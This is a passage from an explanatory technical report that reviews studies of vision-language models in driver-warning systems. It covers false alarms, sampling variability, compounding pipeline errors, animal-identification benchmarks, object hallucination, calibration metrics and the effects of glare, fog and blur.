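Here r is 0 when the worker is far away and 1 when the worker is close. Distant scenes have an average score of b, moving the worker close adds Δ, and ε is the remaining variation between scenes. The model answers "hazard" if the score S is above zero. With invented values of b = 2 and Δ = 1, a distant worker scores about 2 and a close one about 3. The close worker correctly scores higher, but both scores are above zero, so the model raises the alarm both times.

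Most of b came from a worker and an excavator being in the same picture. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11%. The worker's presence affected Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as the worker's distance did, and InternVL's score 3.2 times as much.

A model probably associates deer with roads in much the same way, because people rarely write about a deer near a road unless it is a hazard. It might therefore warn about a deer grazing behind a fence 50 metres from the road, even if it has located the deer correctly. The test had no roads or animals in it, though, so its error rates don't apply to driver warnings.

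### Overreacting to harmless scenes

The tendency extends beyond excavators. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025), by a different team from *Keep Yelling Assistant*, tested 17 VLMs on 100 pairs of images generated with GPT-4o. Each pair showed an emergency and a harmless scene that looked similar. One pair might show a person who needs resuscitation and a first-aid class practising on a mannequin. The team asked each model whether the situation was dangerous or safe.

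The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but called 31% to 96% of the harmless scenes dangerous. GPT-4o caught 98 of the 100 emergencies with a precision of 64.5%, so it raised about 54 false alarms in 100 harmless scenes. The paper's text gives its false-alarm rate as 38%, but that doesn't fit the precision and recall in the results table. Larger models weren't consistently more precise. Four of the models had similar precision, 57% to 68%, on 25 pairs of real photographs.

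In 88% to 98% of the errors, the model identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the danger. One model warned that a car's rear-view mirror could blind a cyclist. However, seven harmless images misled all 17 models, and most of these errors were visual. The models mistook a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster for real ones. A deer on a road sign seems likely to cause the same mistake.

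The researchers then told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. False alarms fell, but the models missed more real emergencies, as happens when a detector's threshold is raised.

These rates are probably much higher than a driver would experience, since the harmless images were designed to look alarming and most stretches of road don't. VLMs also don't always err on the side of caution. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), a model used to find stop signs in driving images had a precision above 85% but a fairly low recall. The difference may be due to the question, since a model asked whether a scene is dangerous has to consider what could go wrong, not just whether an object is present.

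### The same scene, a different warning

A language model may also give different warnings for exactly the same input. Many systems don't always choose the likeliest next word, but draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the less likely words get picked. It divides the raw scores in the softmax formula:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that after "Caution," the model gives these invented raw scores to three possible words:

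| Next word | Raw score | Probability at T = 0.7 | Probability at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2.0 | 55% | 77% |
| Horse | 1.6 | 31% | 20% |
| Animal | 1.0 | 13% | 3% |

Long and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to get varied descriptions, and Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh used 0.3 for their pothole warnings. At 0.7, about three runs in ten would warn of a horse. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, which makes its output much more repeatable. In a moving car, however, each frame differs slightly from the last, and a tiny change can make a different word the most likely.

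*Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* also compared repeated answers to the same 200 images. Some answers changed between runs, but some errors came back every time, so a consistent answer can still be wrong. The changed answers may help identify scenes that are hard to judge.

Switching to another language model can greatly change the warning. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) ran an object detector on scenes that had caused trouble for self-driving cars, such as a horse-drawn wagon in traffic. They gave its output as text to several language models and asked how abnormal each scene was. For one scene, the answers ranged from 5% to 90%.

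*Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, March 2026) is a more systematic comparison by the team behind the Brazilian prototype. It tested three models on 16 selected seven-second scenes with pedestrians close to the car. All three received the same text for each scene, covering the car's speed and braking, the detected objects and their distances, and details of the road. One of them, GPT-4o, also received images. The models could answer only in number codes, including a risk level from 0 to 6, and the prompt included an instruction not to invent missing data.

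| Model | Input | Average risk level | Most common main cause after pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | Lower | Conflict to the side |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Text | Lower | Rear-end collision |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | Highest | Dense traffic |

GPT-4o also rated more scenes at level 4 or above, which the researchers treat as the point where a system might give a strong warning. It cited fewer kinds of evidence than the two text-only models, so an engineer would have less to check. All three models named pedestrians as the main cause most often, but their other choices would direct a driver's attention to different places, such as the gap to the car in front for a rear-end collision or the next lane for a side conflict.

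Carvalho and colleagues combined the differences in risk level, strong warnings, evidence and causes into one disagreement score. It was low in five scenes, medium in six and high in five.

The audit can't show which model was right, because the scenes had no agreed correct answers. GPT-4o may have given higher ratings because of the images, or because it generally rates risk higher than the other two models. Running it on the text alone would have helped distinguish these explanations. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so some of the disagreement could be the random variation described above. All three models are now old, but the audit still shows that a carmaker that replaces the language model in a warning system can't assume the system will behave the same way.

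### How the errors combine

Even if every stage works well, the whole system may not. Suppose the detector finds 95% of deer and gives 90% of those the right class. The language model words 97% of those warnings correctly, and 95% of the correct warnings arrive in time. The share of deer that lead to a correct and timely warning is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.79

So about 21 of every 100 deer don't get a correct warning, although no stage fails more than 10% of the time. Some of these failures are less serious than others. If a warning that calls a deer a "horse" is good enough, the second factor drops out of the calculation and about 88 of every 100 deer get an acceptable warning.

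Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on deer that the earlier stages handled correctly. Engineers often test each stage separately, on all kinds of deer. Several stages may then fail on the same animal, because a distant deer in poor light is hard to find, hard to classify and likely to be reported late. The system's success rate could be anywhere from 77%, if no two failures fall on the same deer, to 90%, the rate of its weakest stage, if the same difficult deer cause all the failures.

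Simple multiplication also fails when a later stage can repair an earlier error. A deer that the detector misses in one frame may turn up in the next. A VLM that receives the image along with the detector's record can change "horse" to "deer", which a text-only model could do only by guessing. But a model that can change labels can also spoil correct ones. If c is the share of labels that were right to begin with, r the share of wrong labels that the model repairs, and s the share of right labels that it spoils, the new share is:

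c(1 − s) + (1 − c)r

If 90% of the labels are correct at first (c = 0.90) and the model repairs 60% of the wrong ones (r = 0.60) without spoiling any correct ones, the share of correct labels rises to 0.96 and the result for the whole chain to 0.84. If the model also spoils 5% of the correct labels, the chain only reaches 0.80. Above 6.7%, it spoils more labels than it repairs. This threshold is low because there are nine times as many correct labels as wrong ones.

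The researchers who measured some of these errors also tried to correct them. Zhou made Qwen's decision depend on the model's internal estimate of whether the worker was close. Qwen then correctly called 58% of safe scenes safe, up from 36%, without missing more hazards. Long and colleagues collected several descriptions of each image from three models and chose the one closest to the consensus. The chosen description was free of hallucinations 87% of the time. This method can't help when the models tend to make the same mistake, as with the seven images that misled all 17 models.

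Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh limited the language model to six actions within the car's own lane because their system can't tell whether the next lane is free. The model therefore can't select a lane change, even when its training makes that choice likely. They also gave the model a confidence value for each pothole's severity, based on how closely six smaller networks agreed.

Correcting errors takes time, though, so a system that gets more labels right may deliver fewer warnings in time. In the 2025 Brazilian prototype, which ran its models in the cloud, Carvalho and colleagues measured about 0.9 to 1.3 seconds for a reply based on text and 1.9 to 2.8 seconds for one that also used the image. At 90 km/h, a car travels 70 metres in 2.8 seconds. If the deer was 78 metres ahead when the model started, it would be 8 metres away by the time the speech synthesiser could start the warning.

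## How often do these models misidentify animals and other road objects?

The deer calculation above used invented rates. Researchers have measured few real rates for animals, and most of those are for models that are small, old or both.

### Animals in online videos

*AniDriveQA* (2025) comes closest to measuring what a driver would want to know. It contains 12,820 pictures of driving scenes with animals, along with questions and reference answers. The researchers extracted 77,119 frames from 236 Bilibili and YouTube videos, used software to select those that seemed to show both an animal and a road, and had people check the results. Half of the final pictures were for training models and half for testing them.

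Eight VLMs that anyone can download had to name the species and say what the animal was doing, such as standing still or crossing the road:

| Model | Species correct | Behaviour correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 77% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 59% | 67% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 59% | 87% |
| Ovis-Clip-Qwen1.5-14B | 57% | 65% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55% | 24% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 51% | 8% |
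| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47% | 12% |

Even the best model got the species wrong in more than a third of the pictures.

The models with the lowest behaviour scores probably failed to phrase their answers in the way the scoring required, rather than being unable to distinguish a standing dog from a running one. InstructBLIP scored 8%, while random guessing among the five behaviours would score about 20%.

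The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B further (fine-tuning) on their own animal pictures, a set of general driving scenes called CODA-LM, or both. The last column gives the model's score out of 100 for describing unusual objects in CODA-LM's test.

| Extra training | Species correct | Behaviour correct | CODA-LM object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 12% | 42 |
| Animal pictures | 74% | 87% | 38 |
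| General driving scenes | 42% | 77% | 75 |
| Both | 75% | 87% | 65 |

Training on general driving scenes made the model slightly worse at naming animals, so a carmaker can't assume that a VLM trained on ordinary traffic will recognise deer. The same training raised the behaviour score from 12% to 77%, even though CODA-LM has fewer than 500 pictures with animals. This supports the idea that the model had scored low mostly because it didn't answer in the right form.

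### How far to trust the animal results

The gain from 47% to 74% may be overstated. Each video supplied 54 pictures on average, and the researchers report splitting the pictures evenly but don't say whether they kept all the pictures from each video together. If they split the pictures at random, the model was tested on many of the same animals and roads it had trained on. This problem doesn't affect the eight models in the first table, which had no such training.

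The choice of pictures probably makes the test easier than real driving. The software kept a frame only if an object detector had found an animal in it, so the test leaves out animals the detector missed. People also tend to upload videos where the animal is easy to see. Since every picture contains an animal, the test can't measure false alarms.

The mix of species differs from that on most roads. Lions make up 10.2% of the animals and deer 7.1%, and there are more elephants than horses. The results give a single accuracy for all species, so a model could do well on lions and elephants and still confuse deer with horses.

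Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. A larger VLM, Qwen-VL 72B, drafted them, and another model suggested corrections, which people then reviewed. If the draft called an elk a deer and nobody noticed, a model that answered "elk" would lose a point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the highest species score, is from the same family as the drafting model and may share some of its mistakes.

*AniDriveQA* also includes scores for free-text answers, such as driving advice, but these deserve little weight. A language model, DeepSeek R1 14B, graded each answer from 1 to 10. Two people graded a sample of the same answers, and their grades had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.43 with the model's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between the two people was 0.39 to 0.60. The researchers nevertheless describe the model's agreement with people as strong, partly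 because another measure, cosine similarity, was above 0.93. That measure is high for almost any two lists of similar positive numbers. If two graders gave completely unrelated grades, each with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, their cosine similarity would be about:

7² / (7² + 1²) = 0.98

LLaVA-1.5-7B without fine-tuning has two scores for driving advice, 52 in one results table and 61 in another. Fine-tuning on animal pictures improved the score by 16 points if 52 is right, or by 7 if 61 is right. The species accuracies don't depend on the grader and are the same in both tables.

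### Unusual objects in traffic

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) built CODA-LM from 9,768 real driving scenes with rare objects or unusual examples of common ones. For one of its tasks, they drew a red rectangle around an object and asked a model what the object was and why it mattered for driving. GPT-4 then graded the reply against a reference answer. This grader was more reliable than the one for the animal pictures. Its rankings of two answers matched people's 84% to 90% of the time.

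Animals share a class called "other objects" with things like traffic islands. On this class, GPT-4V scored 53 out of 100, Gemini-Pro 51 and LLaVA-1.5-7B 34. A model that the team trained on CODA-LM scored 69. Each score covers the model's explanation as well as how it named the object, so it isn't the percentage of objects named correctly. The results for animals also can't be separated from those for the rest of the class.

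The published examples do include clear misidentifications. GPT-4V called a bollard a traffic cone, and LLaVA-1.5-13B called it a crosswalk.

GPT-4V's average score over all classes fell from 56 to 13 when the researchers gave it the rectangle's coordinates as text instead of drawing the rectangle on the picture. Engineers face the same choice when they combine a detector with a VLM in a car. If the detector passes on a deer's position only as numbers, the VLM may describe something else in the image. GPT-4V is an old model, and newer ones may handle coordinates better, but engineers would have to check.

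### More objects overlooked than invented

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, counted objects instead of grading descriptions. They hand-labelled 1,000 daytime front-camera images from Boston in the nuScenes dataset. They then asked LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian on the road, and every traffic light with its colour. The models had to list each object separately, so the correct answer for three cars was "car, car, car".

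The researchers compared the model's list, L, with the true list, G:

H = |L \ G| + |G \ L|

hallucination rate = H / |G ∪ L|

The first part of H counts objects that are only in the model's list, and the second counts those that are only in the true list, so the "hallucinations" include objects the model missed. The rate is H divided by the total number of objects in the two lists, counting each matched object once.

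Suppose an image shows three cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model lists two cars, a truck and a red light. It has listed a truck that isn't there and missed a car and the pedestrian, so H is 3. The combined list has six objects, so the rate is 3/6, or 50%.

| Model | Perfect lists | Average hallucination rate | Objects invented | Objects overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.3% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
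| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.8% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5 | 28.7% | 41.0% | 252 | 1,591 |

This method counts a misidentification as two errors. If a model calls a van a bus, for example, it has overlooked a van and invented a bus. The number of misidentifications therefore can't exceed the number of invented objects. GPT-4o overlooked 2,123 objects and invented 154, so it left at least 1,969 of the overlooked objects (93%) out of its lists altogether. For GPT-4.5, the share is at least 84%. For LLaVA, up to half of the overlooked objects could have been misidentified.

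The test is stricter than a warning system needs. A list that misses one parked car isn't perfect, but the driver may not need to hear about that car. The models were also instructed to leave out anything that wasn't clearly visible, so a model may have been following instructions when it omitted a distant van that the annotators included.

The classes included no animals, so none of these rates applies directly to deer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may well overlook fewer objects.

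### Models small enough to run on board

A car may have no mobile connection on a forest road, so a warning system might need a VLM small enough to run on the car's own computer. Wildlife cameras have the same problem. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four small VLMs for use on these cameras in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (This is not the Zhou who wrote the construction site study.) The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and had to choose from a list of 96 species.

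The models chose the right species 31% to 57% of the time on clear photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife pictures, and 18% to 34% of the time on camera-trap images. BioCLIP, a much smaller model trained specifically on pictures of living things, scored 89% and 71%. Its accuracy fell about as much as the best VLM's, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to blur, poor light and animals partly out of the frame, which also affect a car's camera at dusk.

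Many of these errors would not matter to a driver. Mule deer were among the hardest animals to identify, with only 3.1% of answers correct, because the models confused them with a closely related deer. Accuracy rose to between 77% and 80% when any species from the right order, a broad biological group, counted as correct. Deer, cattle and sheep belong to the same order and horses to another, so "cow" would count as correct for a deer but "horse" would not.

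The errors include missing answers, and the smallest model failed to answer 49% of the multiple-choice questions on camera-trap images. When the models had no list to choose from, 6% to 10% of their answers were names of species that don't exist. In a car, limiting the model to a short list of names would prevent it from inventing species.

Cropping the picture to the animal didn't help here. Average accuracy was 32% with cropping and 34% with the whole image, perhaps because the surroundings give clues about the species. Cropping could help more with a deer 80 metres away, because animals that trigger a wildlife camera are usually close already and there is less to gain from enlarging them.

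Specialist models can be very good at detecting that an animal is present. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, three camera-trap models gave an animal label to between 96.5% and 99.4% of the images that contained one. The model with the highest rate, which had extra British species on its list, also raised the most false alarms. SpeciesNet had a better balance, finding 98.2% of the animals and reporting one in only 7.4% of the empty images. The researchers checked 48 of the apparent false alarms from the model with extra British species and found that at least five images contained a squirrel, rabbit or blackbird that the reference labels had missed.

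Small VLMs also do badly when they have to choose the main hazard in a road scene. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 500 images from Bangladesh, with twelve hazard categories, one of which was an animal or cart in the way. The models chose the right category in 28% to 38% of the images. Always answering "rickshaw" would have scored 41%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave that answer for 426 of the 500 images. The study has no separate score for the animal category.

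The models also had to classify each hazard as immediate or as one that might develop later, such as a deer standing beside the road. They were correct for only 2% to 12% of the images. The form of the answers again partly explains this, because the lowest-scoring model labeled 283 images "both", a label the annotators never used.

### What the newest models get wrong

Current frontier models are much better than most of those above. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

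The researchers also measured consistency by writing the questions in groups of four close variants and checking whether a model answered every variant correctly on every try. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%. The best one reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates don't apply to roads. The questions test general skills such as counting and naming colours, and they are harder for AI than a random set of easy questions because the researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. Still, a model that does this well would probably name a large, clearly visible animal correctly far more often than the best model did on the online videos (64%).

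Models may still misidentify a small deer at dusk, because the remaining errors are mostly visual. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of 24 models on 522 visual tasks, perception caused 53% of the failures and faulty logic only 5%. The perception errors included misjudging an object's size or which way it was facing. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so a second model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

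### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published an error rate for identifying animals in road scenes for any current frontier model or for the in-car systems from Sony, Google and Toyota.

Some other driving studies include animals but give no rates for them. Only one of the 12 scenes that Loukas and colleagues used had an animal, the horse pulling the wagon. They had also given their detector a written description of that scene to look for, which a car on a real road wouldn't have. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) includes a clip of a deer crossing in front of a car. The model's risk score stayed near zero until the deer was on the road. This is only one clip, but a warning based on that score would have come late.

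Tests of whole warning systems, by contrast, give measured rates but no results for animals. *Observe Before You Alert* tested a system called VLAlert on 2,211 simulated collisions filmed from the roadside. VLAlert gave an alert in 88.9% of them, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, without special training, rarely did. But every clip ended in a collision, so a system that alerted constantly would have scored 100%.

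*AniDriveQA* has about 900 pictures of deer but doesn't report results by distance or light, so its figures can't show how often a VLM would report a deer 100 metres away at dusk, or how often it would call that deer a horse. It also has no pictures of empty roads, so it can't show how often a VLM would warn about a deer when the road was clear.

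## What happens in glare, fog and blur, and does the model know it is unsure?

Most of the error rates above come from fairly clear pictures. Low sun, fog, dirt on the lens and the car's movement make pictures worse, so a VLM may get more answers wrong. This is less dangerous if its confidence also falls, because the software can hold back or soften low-confidence warnings. If its confidence stays high, the software has no basis for treating wrong answers differently from right ones.

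### Measuring whether confidence is useful

Suppose a VLM names ten animals at the roadside. It gives five of the names 90% confidence, and three are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as:

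ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is the average confidence across the bin. The gaps in the example are 0.30 (90% against 60%) and 0.20 (60% against 40%). Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.25.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

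Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.305. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence does no better than a coin toss. The five right and five wrong names make 25 pairs. The right name has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong name in 4, and 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + half of 12) / 25, or 0.60.

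Now suppose another model gives the same ten names, but always with a confidence of 50%. Its ECE is a perfect 0, because half of the names are right, and its Brier score improves to 0.25. But its AUROC is only 0.5, and software using that confidence couldn't tell which five names to distrust. A low ECE can therefore be misleading. (Researchers often multiply all three measures by 100, as the rest of this section does.)

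### Still confident in the dark

Software can ask a VLM to state its confidence as a number, or read the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 photos of food, with four possible names for each dish.

The word probabilities were much more useful in moderately bad pictures. In the strongest glare, for example, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B got 13% of the names wrong. Its word probabilities had an AUROC of 91, compared with 69 for its stated confidence.

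Both methods of measuring the model's confidence failed in the dark. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would achieve. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%, and its average word probability fell by 6 points. The AUROC of the word probabilities dropped to 62, with a margin of error that included 50, the level of chance.

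Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, a simple correction that sets the softmax temperature so that confidence best matches accuracy. When Ferdous tried it, it lowered the ECE in most conditions but raised it from 65 to 76 in severe darkness. Ferdous had chosen the temperature using clear photos, where the model was slightly underconfident, so the correction raised its confidence in the dark as well.

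Larger models can also be overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model at naming species in *AniDriveQA*, on 2,000 questions about everyday pictures. The model's average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. The paper notes that this gap may partly come from calculating confidence over very short answers, but animal names such as "deer" are also very short answers. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that confident errors came mostly from visual hallucination, where a model misperceived a detail or reported one that wasn't there.

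### Glare, fog, blur and a dirty lens

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens with driving questions. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, Mercedes-Benz and the University of Massachusetts, gave four sets of questions to five VLMs with at most about 10 billion parameters. Each model answered with clear images and then with four damaged versions of each image.

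The researchers simulated glare by adding a bright spot at a random place in the image, and fog by laying a patchy white layer over it with an opacity of 40% to 80%. They simulated lens occlusion by blurring two to four ovals, as drops or dirt might, and motion blur by smearing the image sideways over 15 to 34 pixels. The deer 80 metres away in the earlier camera example was only 31 pixels wide, so motion blur could smear it across about its own width.

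The results for Qwen3.5-9B on two of the question sets were very different:

| Image | nuScenes: accuracy | nuScenes: ECE | Driving theory: accuracy | Driving theory: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42.1% | 49.5 | 55.8% | 21.5 |
| Glare | 29.5% | 63.4 | 56.4% | 19.8 |
| Fog | 40.6% | 52.2 | 55.3% | 21.9 |
| Motion blur | 41.5% | 51.9 | 55.3% | 21.3 |
| Lens occlusion | 40.9% | 51.2 | 53.8% | 22.6 |

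On the nuScenes questions, glare made Qwen much less accurate but apparently no less confident. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen's average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% in glare.

Glare also lowered the accuracy of three other models on these questions, by 5 to 8 points. The fifth, DriveFusionQA-4B, became 1 point more accurate and its ECE improved slightly, but its AUROC fell from 62 to 55. An engineer who checked only accuracy and ECE would have concluded that glare did this model no harm. (Mammen and colleagues calculated AUROC from a separate uncertainty score, which also measures how much an answer depends on the important parts of the image.)

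On the driving-theory questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points in any condition. With 1,000 questions, changes this small could be due to chance. AUROC was only 49 to 57 even on clear images, so the uncertainty score was little help in finding wrong answers. DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest ECE of the five models but an AUROC of only 49, much like the imaginary model that always gives 50%.

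### Why the driving-theory scores hardly moved

*NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a program to generate questions from the object labels in the nuScenes recordings. One question is whether there are any moving pedestrians in front of a stopped bus. If glare hides the bus or the pedestrians, the model has to guess.

The theory questions come from *DRIVINGVQA* (Corbière, Roburin and colleagues, 2025), which collected questions from practice tests for the French driving licence and kept only those that need the picture. GPT-4o still scored 33% without the picture, compared with 59% with it and 20% for random answers. Knowledge of driving therefore helps a model answer some of the questions without the picture, and a model that relies mainly on such knowledge loses little accuracy when the picture gets worse.

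Another possible explanation is that the theory questions depend on larger objects, such as a road sign or a lorry, which remain recognisable through blur. Repeating the questions with a black image would help show which explanation is right, but Mammen and colleagues report no such test. A question about a deer is more like the nuScenes questions, since the model cannot infer from traffic rules whether an animal is there.

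A third set, STRIDE-QA, tested distances and directions. An answer counted as correct if the distance was within 25% and the direction within 10 degrees. For a deer 80 metres away, anything from 60 to 100 metres would pass the distance part. The best model got 18.1% right on clear images. (The fourth set has only 50 questions, too few to show the effect of each kind of damage.)

### Pointing the model to the right part of the picture

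*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that a VLM's deeper layers often pick out the right part of an image even when the model's answer is wrong. It proposed Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which highlights that part of the image to help the model use it.

Mammen and colleagues tried VEA on all five models, with mixed results. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the nuScenes questions in glare by 5.4 points, less than half of what the model had lost to glare. Alpamayo-1.5, which Nvidia designed for driving, gained 3 to 9 points on the nuScenes questions and about 7 on driving theory, but lost up to 4 on distances and directions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got worse on the nuScenes questions in every condition.

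Higher accuracy didn't always bring better confidence estimates. On the theory questions, Alpamayo's accuracy rose but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all worsened. VEA usually added up to a second per answer, but for one model on STRIDE-QA it added up to 3 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 75 metres.

### Plausible answers to a black picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, had already run the black-image test on other driving questions. They tested 12 VLMs on their benchmark, DriveBench, which has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They gave the models clear images, images damaged in one of 15 ways, and black images that left them only the text of the question.

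Some questions asked how an object was moving and offered three possible answers. GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clear images and 59.5% with black images. Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 59.0% to 56.5%, and the larger Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. The 72B model's drop is a better sign, because answers that depend on the picture should get worse without it. People got 93.3% right with clear images.

The models could beat the 33% expected from random guessing because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame. Those clues and general knowledge of traffic often make "going ahead" a good guess. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers to make this kind of guessing harder. In the original driving data, about 79% of the answers about the car's own next move were "going straight".

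In tests with simulated water on the lens, several models listed pedestrians and traffic lights that weren't visible. In a car, the same error could produce a "watch for deer" warning on any forest road. The warning would sound sensible and sometimes be right by luck, but it would give the driver no information about what the camera had recorded.

The models could often recognise poor images when asked. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the right type of weather or lighting problem in the image 77% of the time. When a question mentioned the problem, some models replied that the image was too poor to answer from, but they rarely did so otherwise. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points when the question mentioned darkness, partly because it guessed less often.

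In one darkened DriveBench scene, GPT-4o correctly identified a bus and a pedestrian, so the benchmark doesn't show that VLMs always ignore poor images. Mammen and colleagues also found that newer models often kept an AUROC above 50, the score for random guessing, on nuScenes questions with damaged images, so the models still made some use of those images.

### Which damage hides hazards and which invents them

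The kind of image damage affects whether misses or false alarms become more likely. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar model as their image encoder.

Richards compared each of 2,000 road images with sentences about hazards, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and about safe roads, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score is the best match from the first group minus the best match from the second:

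Λ(x) = maxₕ s(x, h) − maxₙ s(x, n)

Here, s is the match between image x and a sentence, h stands for the hazard sentences, and n stands for the safe ones. A score above zero means "hazard". Suppose an image matches the cyclist sentence at 0.24 and the clear-lane sentence at 0.23. If blur lowers only the first match to 0.22, the result changes to "safe".

Richards damaged the images in seven ways, at five strengths each, and counted how often the verdict changed:

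| Damage | Hazard became safe | Safe became hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Gaussian (even) blur | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Lower resolution | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Occlusion | 2.5% | 15.3% |

The percentages are shares of all images. Uniform blur and covering part of the image changed a similar number of verdicts, but blur mostly changed them from hazard to no hazard, while covering mostly did the reverse. Low light, the condition closest to dusk, changed three and a half times as many verdicts from hazard to no hazard as the other way.

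These figures show changes in verdict rather than error rates, because Richards had no record of which scenes were truly hazardous. None of the sentences mentioned an animal. Richards also found that the amount of change in CLIP's internal description of the image only moderately predicted how much the hazard score would change, so a developer can't rely on that measure alone to find the dangerous cases.

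### Real snow, fog and night

The tests so far added the damage by computer. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, used recordings from real drives in rain, sleet, snow and fog, by day and by night. The models received the camera image along with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps. The test has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, including these:

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
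|---|---|---|
| How clearly does this sensor show the object? | 44% | 54% |
| Which sensor shows it most reliably? | 19% | 28% |
| Where is the risk? | 53% | 68% |
| Is this path safe? | 54% | 72% |
| What should the car do when visibility is poor? | 92% | 99.8% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can choose caution but often can't locate the danger. This may give the models too much credit for choosing caution, since the last question calls for a cautious answer and a model could score well by giving one every time. General caution might be enough for Sony's mildest prompt, which tells the driver to get ready to take over, but a model has to locate the risk to warn of a deer on the right.

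Gemini's scores may also be too high because an earlier step used the same model to refine the questions and labels, but people then checked the questions against the sensor data.

Bad weather didn't always lower the scores. On the first question in the table, GPT-5 was right 40% of the time in normal weather, 54% in sleet and 38% in fog. The scenes were different for each kind of weather, so some of the sleet scenes may have been easier.

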